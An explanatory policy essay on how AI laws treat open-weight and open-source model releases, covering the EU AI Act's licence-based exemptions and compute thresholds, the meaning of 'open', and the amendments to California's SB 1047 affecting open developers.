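# Open-source exemptions in AI law and how hard they would be to narrow

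## Open releases, legal exemptions and the argument about them

An open-source exemption in AI law frees developers who publish their models from a duty that developers of similar private models must meet. The European Union included one in its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Open-source developers fought California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed the same year. Later state laws and US federal policy have their own provisions for open releases. Supporters of lenient treatment argue that open models benefit research, competition and users' independence. Critics fear that this leniency will eventually cover a model capable of serious harm, when nobody can recall the model and few politicians want to tighten the rules.

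### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. They are also the expensive part of a model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts.

Lawmakers who want a rough proxy for capability often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By that rule, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 at which the EU presumes "systemic risk", its category for the most capable general-purpose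 models.

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, which adjusts a model's weights for a new purpose. A hospital can fine-tune a general model to take medical notes, or a university can adapt one to a minority language. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can undo this the same way. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often missed the change.

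Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. Every request passes through machines the company runs, so it can filter and log requests, repair the model and cut off access. In the summer of 2026, this control let Anthropic, an American AI company, withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people and later restore it. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It thought the order was mistaken and objected that officials had shown it only a narrow way around the model's safeguards (Anthropic,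 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). By 1 July it had restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

On 27 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that, by independent measures, the model is within one generation of the leading American models. A government with power over Moonshot could make it close its service and take down its download page, but could not switch off the copies on other people's machines.

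A developer who publishes a model's weights loses three kinds of control at once. The most important is the ability to recall the model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes partial substitutes, such as adding fingerprints that let investigators trace a modified model to its source, or watching for abuse on comparable hosted systems to infer what users of the downloaded model may be doing. It concludes that these do not fully make up for the loss. Finally, the developer cannot keep safeguards in place or make anyone install a repaired version. The most promising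 technical answer may be to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In one result that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, this was ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

Few people dispute that developers cannot control model weights after releasing them, or that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter defending open models whose signatories include Google, Meta and OpenAI, concedes both points.

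People who build on open models see the same permanence as an advantage. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, calls it "durable permission", meaning that the original developer cannot take the software away from those who rely on it. A business that had built its product on Fable 5 lost its supplier on 12 June, but a similar order would not have affected one running downloaded weights on its own computers. Local copies also let users keep sensitive data in-house and let outside researchers examine a model in ways they cannot when it is available only through a company's servers. A recall power strong enough to remove a dangerous model would take these assurances away from users of harmless ones.

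### Open-weight and open-source

Many people call any downloadable model "open source", but the term overstates what most of these models' developers have shared. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains definitions of the term, approved one for AI in October 2024. According to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, the definition calls for the weights, the code that built and trained the system, the code that assembled the dataset, and either the full training data or enough information to reproduce it. Few prominent releases come close to meeting this definition. Meta, for instance, released its Llama models without training code and under a restrictive licence.

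Enthusiasts also disagree about what "open" means. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a large online forum for people who run models at home, found that one camp wanted everything needed to rebuild the model, while another thought the older software definition required much less. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers (2026) tried to standardise the terms with a non-binding list of four labels, while conceding that their meaning remains contested. The ministers reserve "Open Weights AI" for weights released free of charge, with the code to run them, under an open-source licence. If the licence limits commercial use, geography or purpose, they use the label "Weights Available AI".

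Researchers usually define openness more broadly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the licence restricts their use, because releasing the weights is what causes the developer to lose control. An open-weight model in this sense is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whatever else the developer withholds. Many such models do not have a free and open-source licence, which lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the material.

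The difference matters legally because the EU's exemption depends on the licence, while most of the danger depends on the weights. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although the licence forbade it. If licence terms do so little to prevent misuse, an exemption based on them will select models by a criterion only loosely related to risk. It could exclude a weak model whose licence prohibits weapons use and cover a much more capable model whose licence does not.

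### Four ways a law can go easy on open releases

Laws can be lenient towards open releases by quite different routes. All the rules in this table are invented.

| Form of relief | Invented example | Effect on two identical models, one open and one closed |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | "Developers must publish a safety report on each model, unless they release it under a free and open-source licence." | Only the closed developer must report. |
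| Coverage threshold | "Developers must publish a safety report on each model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train." | Both must report, or neither. |
| Control-based duty | "Developers must be able to shut down every copy of a model that they still control." | The same rule binds both, but it does not reach copies that others have downloaded. |
| Silence | "Chatbot providers must tell users that they are talking to a machine." | Neither owes anything for publishing weights, because the law does not mention it. |

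Only the rule with the "unless" clause is strictly an exemption, because the duty would apply if the same model lacked an open licence. A compute threshold has no such clause, though it can have much the same effect for a while. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), California's frontier AI law does not cover most open-weight models because the few models known or projected to exceed its threshold of 10^26 FLOP are closed. The law would apply to an open model above that threshold just as it does to a closed one.

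Control-based duties exist because some obligations are impossible to meet once weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of compulsory watermarks on a language model's output, which users of an open model can remove. A legislature that imposes such a duty on everyone has in effect banned open release, and members of the forum in *Open AI in the Wild* read the "kill switch" in SB 1047 in roughly that way. Limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control avoids the ban. The wording can stay neutral, since a closed developer could not shut down stolen copies of its model either, but in practice the relief goes overwhelmingly to developers who chose to release their weights.

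Statutes do not always keep these forms of exemption separate. Slater argues that "open" should not mean exempt and that duties should follow what an actor knows and controls. Yet one change he praises is to a California law that makes operating systems pass on users' age ranges. The change was made for reasons of control, but it exempts anyone who distributes software under licence terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it.

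The four forms are discussed together because each can contribute to a release norm, a shared expectation about when publishing weights is acceptable. An exemption does so openly, by recording a legislature's view that open releases merit lighter treatment. The other forms work through habit. If many developers publish weights without filing anything, companies, investors and the businesses that build on the models may come to see that as normal, whether the cause was an exemption clause, a numerical threshold or the absence of a law. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard in 2025 for when an advanced model is safe to publish, so one company could release a model that another would have judged too dangerous. How strongly legal relief shapes these expectations is harder to establish than what the statutes contain, so the claim about norms is less certain.

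### The argument for settling the terms early

The case for acting early on exemptions can be set out in four premises.

1. AI laws and policies relieve open releases of duties, or build the expectation that they will.
2. Models that benefit from this relief can reach dangerous capability.
3. The relief becomes hard to withdraw.
4. Withdrawal after a dangerous release comes too late.

The conclusion is that lawmakers should decide in advance which models get the exemption, up to what level of capability, and what happens when a model passes that level.

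The opening premise rests partly on statutes, but it also covers signals that relieve nobody of a legal duty. For example, Hess (2026) wrote in August, in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, that the Trump administration's review of new frontier models reportedly leaves out open-weight models by US companies. Since the review is voluntary, the omission removes no obligation, but developers may still learn from it what to expect.

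In the second premise, a dangerous capability is a level of ability, for example in cyberattack or weapons development, at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards are needed. The premise holds only if open models reach such a level while the relief still applies to them. There is also the question of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A dangerous model can add little risk if five similar ones are already in circulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that applying this reasoning to release after release can let many small additions grow into a large total.

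The claim that exemptions would be hard to withdraw is about politics and law. Scholars call a rule entrenched when it is harder to change than to keep. Whether these exemptions are entrenched is an empirical question, and the argument could fail if they are not.

The last premise is the best supported, because a release cannot be undone. It needs a limit, though, because changing the law after a dangerous release is too late for that model but can still govern the next one, which will probably be more capable. The loss from waiting therefore depends on how much harm the first dangerous model can do on its own.

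The last two premises, that law changes slowly and that released copies can't be recalled, reinforce each other. If lawmakers could narrow an exemption in a week, they might wait for test results and act just before a worrying release, provided that someone ran the tests and told them the results. If copies could be recalled, a slow legislature could fix its mistake afterwards. If both premises hold, lawmakers can do neither and can rely only on terms agreed in advance.

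The idea of setting release standards before a dangerous model exists is older than most of the laws in question. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) advised developers and governments to accept that some models would be too risky to open-source, at least initially, and called for joint standards on which components to release and when. According to the paper, some of those models might become safe to open-source later, as society grew more resilient and safeguards improved. Standards set in advance could therefore include conditions for loosening restrictions as well as for imposing them.

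There are two main replies. The first is that the relief already excludes dangerous models. For instance, *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) notes that the EU's exception is only partial for general-purpose models and does not cover those with systemic risk. The second is that open releases deserve lasting protection because their benefits depend on people being able to rely on them. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* gives another reason for protection, arguing that government restriction is currently a greater threat than the models.

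The replies can conflict. If compute thresholds and systemic-risk categories keep the exemptions from covering dangerous models, it is because lawmakers set those limits and can change them as models change. Durable protection would make the limits harder to change. Microsoft and the other signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", so much of their disagreement with the four-premise argument is about timing and which error would be easier to correct.

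## The EU AI Act's exemption for free and open-source models

The EU AI Act eases duties on open-source releases in four places, which Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists: Article 2(12) on AI systems, Article 25(4) on components, Article 53(2) on documentation for general-purpose models and Article 54(6) on representatives in the EU. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this law kept the wording of Article 2(12), and the European Commission's online edition of the Act marks no change to Article 53.

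### The four provisions

The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, which is the trained network itself, from a system, which is what people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Under Article 2(12), the Act does not apply to systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone markets them or puts them into service as "high-risk" (ranking job applicants is an example), or they fall under the prohibitions in Article 5 or under Article 50, which covers chatbots and synthetic media. Most of the Act's duties on systems attach to those same categories, so the exemption removes few of them. An open-source chatbot, for example, must still tell people that they are talking to a machine. An open-source spam filter is exempt, but it would have had few duties under the Act anyway.

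Article 25(4) requires a company that builds a high-risk system to have written agreements with the suppliers of its models, tools and components, setting out the information and technical help they will provide. Suppliers who publish a tool or component under a free and open-source licence need no such agreement. In Recital 89, one of the Act's introductory notes, legislators say they would rather encourage these developers to adopt common documentation practices, such as model cards. But the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, Article 25(4) requires a medical software company that downloads an open-weight general-purpose model to have an agreement with a developer who may not know the company exists.

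The relief for general-purpose models is in Articles 53 and 54. Article 53 puts four duties on each "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name:

- keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems;
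- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs that rights holders have declared;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documentation for ten years and deals with the authorities. Providers of qualifying open-source models need not prepare either kind of documentation or, under Article 54(6), appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, and must cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

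The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote two of the legislators' reasons for the exemption, both from Recital 102: open models can contribute to research and economic growth, and a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage has already been highly transparent. In Recital 104, the legislators add that releasing a model does not necessarily reveal its training data or how the developer respected copyright, so the duties on those two points still apply.

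This reasoning is weaker for test results, because the weights do not reveal what a developer's own evaluations found, just as they do not reveal the training data. The exemption nonetheless covers the documentation of those findings. Outsiders can run their own tests on an open model, and the Commission can request information and evaluate models itself. But if an official wanted to know how well a model could write malicious code, a closed developer would already have documentation, while an open developer might not.

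The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The provider must then meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 54, whatever the licence. It must also notify the Commission, test the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not forbid the provider from publishing the weights.

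The exemption removes only duties about paperwork and representation. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP has no systemic-risk duties, whether it is open or closed, unless the Commission designates it. If a dangerous open model escapes the Act's safety duties, it will be because of the systemic-risk threshold, which applies to closed models too. The first premise of the argument for settling terms early therefore holds for the EU in a rather weak form, because the Act relieves open releases of some duties but not the ones that matter most to people worried about catastrophic misuse.

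The exemption may matter more as a signal of how other jurisdictions will legislate. The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), advised companies to treat the open-source exceptions as a guide to how other jurisdictions would probably write theirs.

### What counts as free and open-source

The Act does not specify which licences qualify or when giving a model away counts as selling it. The European Commission addressed both questions in its guidelines of 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

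These rules apply only to general-purpose models. As an indicator that a model is general-purpose, the Commission uses training compute above 10^23 FLOP combined with the ability to generate language, or to produce images or video from text. The Commission says developers typically use roughly this much compute to train a model with one billion weights on a large amount of data. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, such a model would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The indicator can be wrong in either direction. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be.

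For the Act to apply, the provider must also supply the model "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include supplying it free of charge. Some hobby and academic releases may therefore fall outside the Act regardless of their licence. The boundary is unclear because the Commission lists a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, but says each case needs its own assessment.

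To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence that withholds any one of these rights fails. The Commission gives these examples of terms that disqualify a model:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use;
- a ban on distributing the model or its components;
- a requirement for an additional licence above a certain number of users;
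- a requirement for a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

A licence may require credit to the original developer and require anyone who redistributes the model to keep the same or comparable terms. It may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that these safety terms are proportionate and don't unfairly single out particular users. A ban on weapons development could therefore be compatible with the exemption, which reduces the danger that the EU penalises cautious licences. The guidelines are not quite consistent on this, because the Commission says in an earlier paragraph that the licence should impose no restrictions on use beyond attribution and distribution terms. Under the G7's scheme, a model whose licence bans weapons development would be "Weights Available AI" rather than "Open Weights AI".

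The rules on money are harder to apply, because many companies publish weights to attract customers for something else. Under Recital 103, the exceptions do not cover components that are sold "or otherwise monetised, including through the provision of technical support or other services". On a strict reading, a company that gave its model away and sold help with running it would lose the exemption. The Commission reads the recital more generously. It considers a model monetised if users must buy support to get access to it, if it would not work without a paid service, if commercial users must pay while academics do not, or if it can be used only on the provider's own platform, which charges for access or shows advertisements. A provider can sell optional support without losing the exemption, and can also sell premium versions with advanced features as long as the open model remains freely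 usable.

The Commission is stricter than the Act's recital about personal data. In the Commission's view, collecting users' data as a condition of access counts as monetisation unless the sole purpose is the model's security. The recital also allows data to be used to improve compatibility and interoperability. A court could disagree with the Commission.

Finally, the provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and usage. The usage information includes the model's capabilities and limitations, the kinds of input and output it handles, and what people need to build it into a system.

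Many people who fine-tune a model will never become providers. Under the Commission's test, someone becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need cover only the modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that developers of commercial models could state in their licences that anyone who releases a modified version under their own name becomes its provider, but warns that adding such terms to an open-source model could put the exemption at risk.

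### Four worked cases

The table shows how these rules apply to four invented text models that their developers supply commercially in the EU. All four developers publish the weights, architecture and usage information, and none charges for access. Two release their models under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. In the table, "documentation" covers both kinds described in Article 53. The duty to appoint a representative applies only to developers outside the EU.

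| Model | Documentation and EU representative | Copyright policy and training summary | Systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model: Apache licence, 4 × 10^24 FLOP | No | Yes | No |
| Large model: Apache licence, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capped model: 4 × 10^24 FLOP, licence limits the number of users | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tune: 5 × 10^24 FLOP of further training on the large model | No, if the large model's compute is known | No, on the same condition | No, on the same condition |

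The small model's training compute is 40 times the indicator for a general-purpose model but less than half the systemic-risk threshold, so its developer gets the full benefit of the exemption. The developer must still keep track of compute, because the Commission treats everything it does to the model after the main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the developer used more than another 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train the model further, the total would exceed the threshold and the exemption would end.

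The large model's developer gets no exemption for using an open licence. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will, which can mean before training finishes. It may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It can't avoid the classification by citing safeguards, because the Commission treats those as part of managing the risk. Some of the duties also work poorly for models with published weights. Protecting servers from theft does little for a model anyone can download, and the developer will often learn of serious incidents only if other people report them.

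A developer loses the exemption if its licence caps the number of users, even if the cap is so high that only a few giant companies would ever reach it. Meta's Llama licences contain such a clause, requiring separate permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. If two downloadable models took equal compute to train, and one has a capped licence while the other has a free and open-source one, only the capped model needs the documentation that the exemption waives. If the capped model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, its licence would make no difference, because its developer would have to meet all the obligations anyway.

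For the fine-tune, a third of the large model's compute is 10^25 FLOP. The modifier used half that, so it does not become a provider and has no duties under Articles 53 to 55. (If it builds a high-risk system with the result, the rules for high-risk systems still apply.)

The answer changes if the modifier cannot know or estimate how much compute the large model took. The European Commission then uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the modifier's 5 × 10^24 exceeds. The modifier would become the provider of a model with systemic risk, and would have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The modifier of an open-weight model should be able to avoid this by estimating the compute, because anyone can count the weights and the developer may have disclosed the number of training tokens. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%,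 and the modifier's compute is far enough below 10^25 that a rough estimate would be enough.

A relative threshold also gives more freedom to people who modify larger models. Someone who used the same 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the small model would become a provider, because a third of that model's training compute is only about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission argues that training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would treat equivalent modifications differently.

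That defence doesn't deal with the modifications that worry safety researchers most. Removing a model's refusals may take a tiny fraction of the original compute. This could count as a significant change in systemic risk under the Commission's general test, but in its FAQ on the guidelines, the Commission describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. Even a stricter rule would be hard to enforce against anonymous modifiers, so most of the burden falls on the original developer before release.

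### How the exemption came about

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act classified AI systems largely by their use. General-purpose models were not part of this initial draft, as the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes, so there were no rules for such models from which to exempt open ones. Member states' governments moved towards such rules in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, when their negotiating position extended some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems.

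The European Parliament went further in June 2023, exempting open-source components in general but not "foundation models", then the usual term for large general-purpose models. Under its Article 28b, developers of foundation models would have had to identify and reduce risks, document their models and register them in an EU database, with or without an open licence. An academic group publishing a modest language model would have faced much the same obligations as OpenAI.

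Six organisations responded in July with a policy paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They were Creative Commons, the research group EleutherAI, the code-hosting company GitHub, Hugging Face, the dataset builder LAION and the advocacy group Open Future. They asked for "proportional requirements" for foundation models that would distinguish between uses and ways of developing them, including open-source development. They wanted Article 28b rewritten but accepted that there would be some requirements, which was a narrower demand than an exemption for everything with an open licence. GitHub warned in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* that the Act might treat upstream projects "as if they are commercial products or deployed AI systems", at the expense of individual developers and non-profit researchers.

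In November 2023, a joint paper by France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. The French company Mistral, which had published its first open-weight model that September, also argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying models. Both proposals would have exempted closed models as well as open ones from binding rules on the models themselves. Mistral would also have benefited from a narrower exemption for open releases alone, which would have covered models like its first.

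Negotiators reached a political deal in December. Parliament kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, but only those with systemic risk would have to assess and reduce risks. France and Germany had wanted self-regulation and instead got a much lighter regime for most models, with codes of practice that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. The open-source coalition got relief from documentation duties for models below the systemic-risk tier, but the most capable open models got no exemption. Legislators also stated in Recital 103 that making components available through open repositories is not in itself monetisation.

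It is hard to say how much of this was due to lobbying by open-source developers. The two-tier structure already spared small projects the heaviest duties regardless of licence, which addressed part of the developers' complaint. The exemption then removed some of the remaining paperwork. Removing the exemption later would take a modest benefit from a large, organised group and bring little direct gain in safety.

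### Open-washing

Critics call it "open-washing" when a company describes a model as open but withholds much of what openness implies. The EU exemption gives companies another reason to do this, since the label can now spare them compliance work as well as attract users. A company might let anyone download the weights but attach restrictive terms, or use a permissive licence but withhold its training data and code.

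The Commission's guidelines deal fairly well with restrictive terms. User caps and non-commercial clauses disqualify a model however it is marketed, as does making the free version work only with a paid service. Safety terms are the main unresolved problem, because a company could present a restriction that protects its business as a safety measure, and the Commission would have to judge whether the restriction was proportionate.

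*Open Source and AI*, by the consultancy inno3, criticises the EU AI Act's notion of open source because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor the ability to replicate a model. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires the training code and detailed information about the data, but the EU asks for neither. The Act does require a summary of the training data, which helps rights holders and researchers see broadly what went into a model, but closed developers must publish one too, so it is not something that companies give in return for the exemption.

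A developer can therefore publish weights under the Apache licence, withhold its data, code and evaluation results, and owe regulators less documentation than a closed competitor. This is arguably reasonable. People can run and modify a model without its training data, and requiring developers to release all of that data could exclude many useful models, including some whose developers have no legal right to redistribute it.

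The case for the exemption is weaker for evaluation results. Developers could share these results with regulators without publishing their data or giving up trade secrets, and the results are more relevant to a model's dangers than most of what the exemption requires developers to publish. A narrower exemption could still excuse open developers from preparing documentation for other companies but require them to give regulators their test results. The burden on small projects would depend on how much testing the law required. It should be low for a company that had tested its model before release.

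## The open-source dispute over California's SB 1047

The EU exempts open developers mainly from paperwork. California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, proposed heavier duties. Developers would have to test very large models for catastrophic dangers and hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill never contained an open-source exemption, but Wiener and his colleagues eased its terms for open developers through a coverage threshold and duties that depended on whether the developer controlled the model. Critics still argued that the bill would stop companies from publishing their best models.

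### What the bill asked of developers

The first version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024, or one likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The second test would have covered cheaper models as training became more efficient. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, Senator Wiener then told a town hall that he would limit the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million to train, and by June the bill no longer included the benchmark test. An analysis for a June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the threshold compute. The bill would therefore not have applied to any existing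 model, open or closed.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines the "critical harms" that developers had to guard against. These include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also include mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting largely on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Other harms of similar severity count too. The bill excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and so adopts a version of marginal risk.

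Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test it, keep the results, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill would have barred release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. The state attorney general would have enforced these duties.

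The duties extended to a model's derivatives, including copies, fine-tuned versions and combinations with other software. Before releasing a model openly, a developer would therefore have had to judge what others might turn it into.

### How the terms for open releases changed

The California Legislature amended the bill ten times between March and August 2024. The table compares the provisions that mattered most to open developers.

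| Provision | February | June | Final text (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer must be able to shut down | All copies and derivatives in the control of "a person" | The covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Fine-tuning that makes the modifier responsible | No amount | First more than 25% of the original training compute, then at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing more than $10 million |
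| Standard for the developer's precautions | "Reasonable assurance", or reasonably excluding a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Open-source representation | An advisory committee | An advisory committee and one of five board seats | One of nine board seats |

The shutdown rule caused the most alarm. Because the February text did not specify which "person" it meant, a broad reading would have required developers to shut down copies on other people's computers. Trade associations objected in May, in a letter published by SIIA (2024), a software industry group, that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into the models themselves. Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, insisted that the duty ended once a developer had published the weights. An early June amendment was meant to make this explicit by excluding copies obtained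 under standard licences, but the California Chamber of Commerce found the wording hard to interpret. The Assembly committee then limited the rule to derivatives "controlled by a developer", and the final text put the same limit on covered models, so publishing weights did not break the rule. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters still had to be able to shut down machines running customers' models, so someone running an open model at that scale could have lost service.

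The February text also had no point at which someone who modified a model took over responsibility for it. Open-source developers objected, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that Wiener had promised to relieve them of liability for heavily fine-tuned models. By early June, the modifier took over after using more than 25% of the original training compute. The Assembly committee's amendments replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The two lines are close for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. For one trained with 10^27, however, the fixed line relieved the original developer after 3% rather than 25%. (The EU later chose a relative line, a third of the original compute.)

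The committee doubted that developers could meet even the new standard. It cited a leak suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of the training data. Yet the original developer would have remained responsible for modifications that used almost a third as much compute as the original training.

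In August Wiener added the $10 million condition. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes it as further protection for the open-source ecosystem, added after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. The condition would have changed little at first, because if 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, and anyone who reached the compute threshold would already have spent more than $10 million. Its benefit was that the dollar threshold would have been harder to change, since from 2027 a state agency could change the compute threshold, but only the legislature could change the dollar amount, apart from inflation adjustments.

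This permanence would also have weakened the law as computing became cheaper. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, predicted in *Guide to SB 1047* that 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million by 2027. A new model trained with that much compute would then have fallen outside the law without anyone voting to exclude it, and the agency could not have brought it back. The Assembly committee had noticed the problem in June and said that fixing it might take new legislation. Relief of this kind is deliberately hard to withdraw, because a threshold that an agency could move would have reassured open developers less.

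The standard of precaution changed more gradually. In February, a developer could avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination" that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had, or nearly had, a hazardous capability. The California Legislature later softened this test to "reasonable assurance". The Assembly committee then removed the option, partly because developers had to make the determination before the model existed.

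"Reasonable assurance" remained the standard for developers' safety plans, and on 8 August Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) complained that it was open-ended. They compared an open-source developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. A week later, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, which required developers to act as a reasonable person would. The change was part of a package of amendments that drew heavily on suggestions from Anthropic. Developers still had to test for dangerous derivatives, a requirement the three organisations had also complained about.

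The Assembly committee's amendments gave a new state body power to accredit auditors and adjust the compute thresholds. The committee wanted a board with varied perspectives to supervise the body, so it reserved one of the five seats for a member of the open-source community. In August Wiener removed the body from the bill and expanded the board to nine, mostly by adding experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The open-source member would still have voted on regulations, but with less weight.

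The committee also made one change that was worse for open developers. The February version of the bill required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee thought this arguably meant only that they should try not to release it, so it replaced the wording with a prohibition. After that change, Wiener's assurance in May that the bill did not "ban training or deployment of any models" was no longer accurate.

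### A $2 million fine-tune

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing to train a covered model and publishes the weights. A stranger then spends $2 million fine-tuning a copy to attack industrial software, and uses it to do $600 million of damage to California's power grid. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, $2 million buys about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, far below every fine-tuning threshold in the bill.

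The size of that budget would have made no difference under the February text. The modified copy was a derivative, and the main duties fell on the developer of the original. If that developer had made a positive safety determination that took later fine-tuning into account, it had few duties left when it published the model. It would have been in violation only if the determination was unreasonable, for example because it had ignored a risk that other developers had identified.

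Without a determination, the developer would have had to put reasonable safeguards in place to stop people from using the model, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm. It would also have had to set reasonable requirements for anyone who built on the model, and not publish it if an unreasonable risk remained. A stranger who misused the model would have had almost no obligations under the bill, though existing criminal law would have applied.

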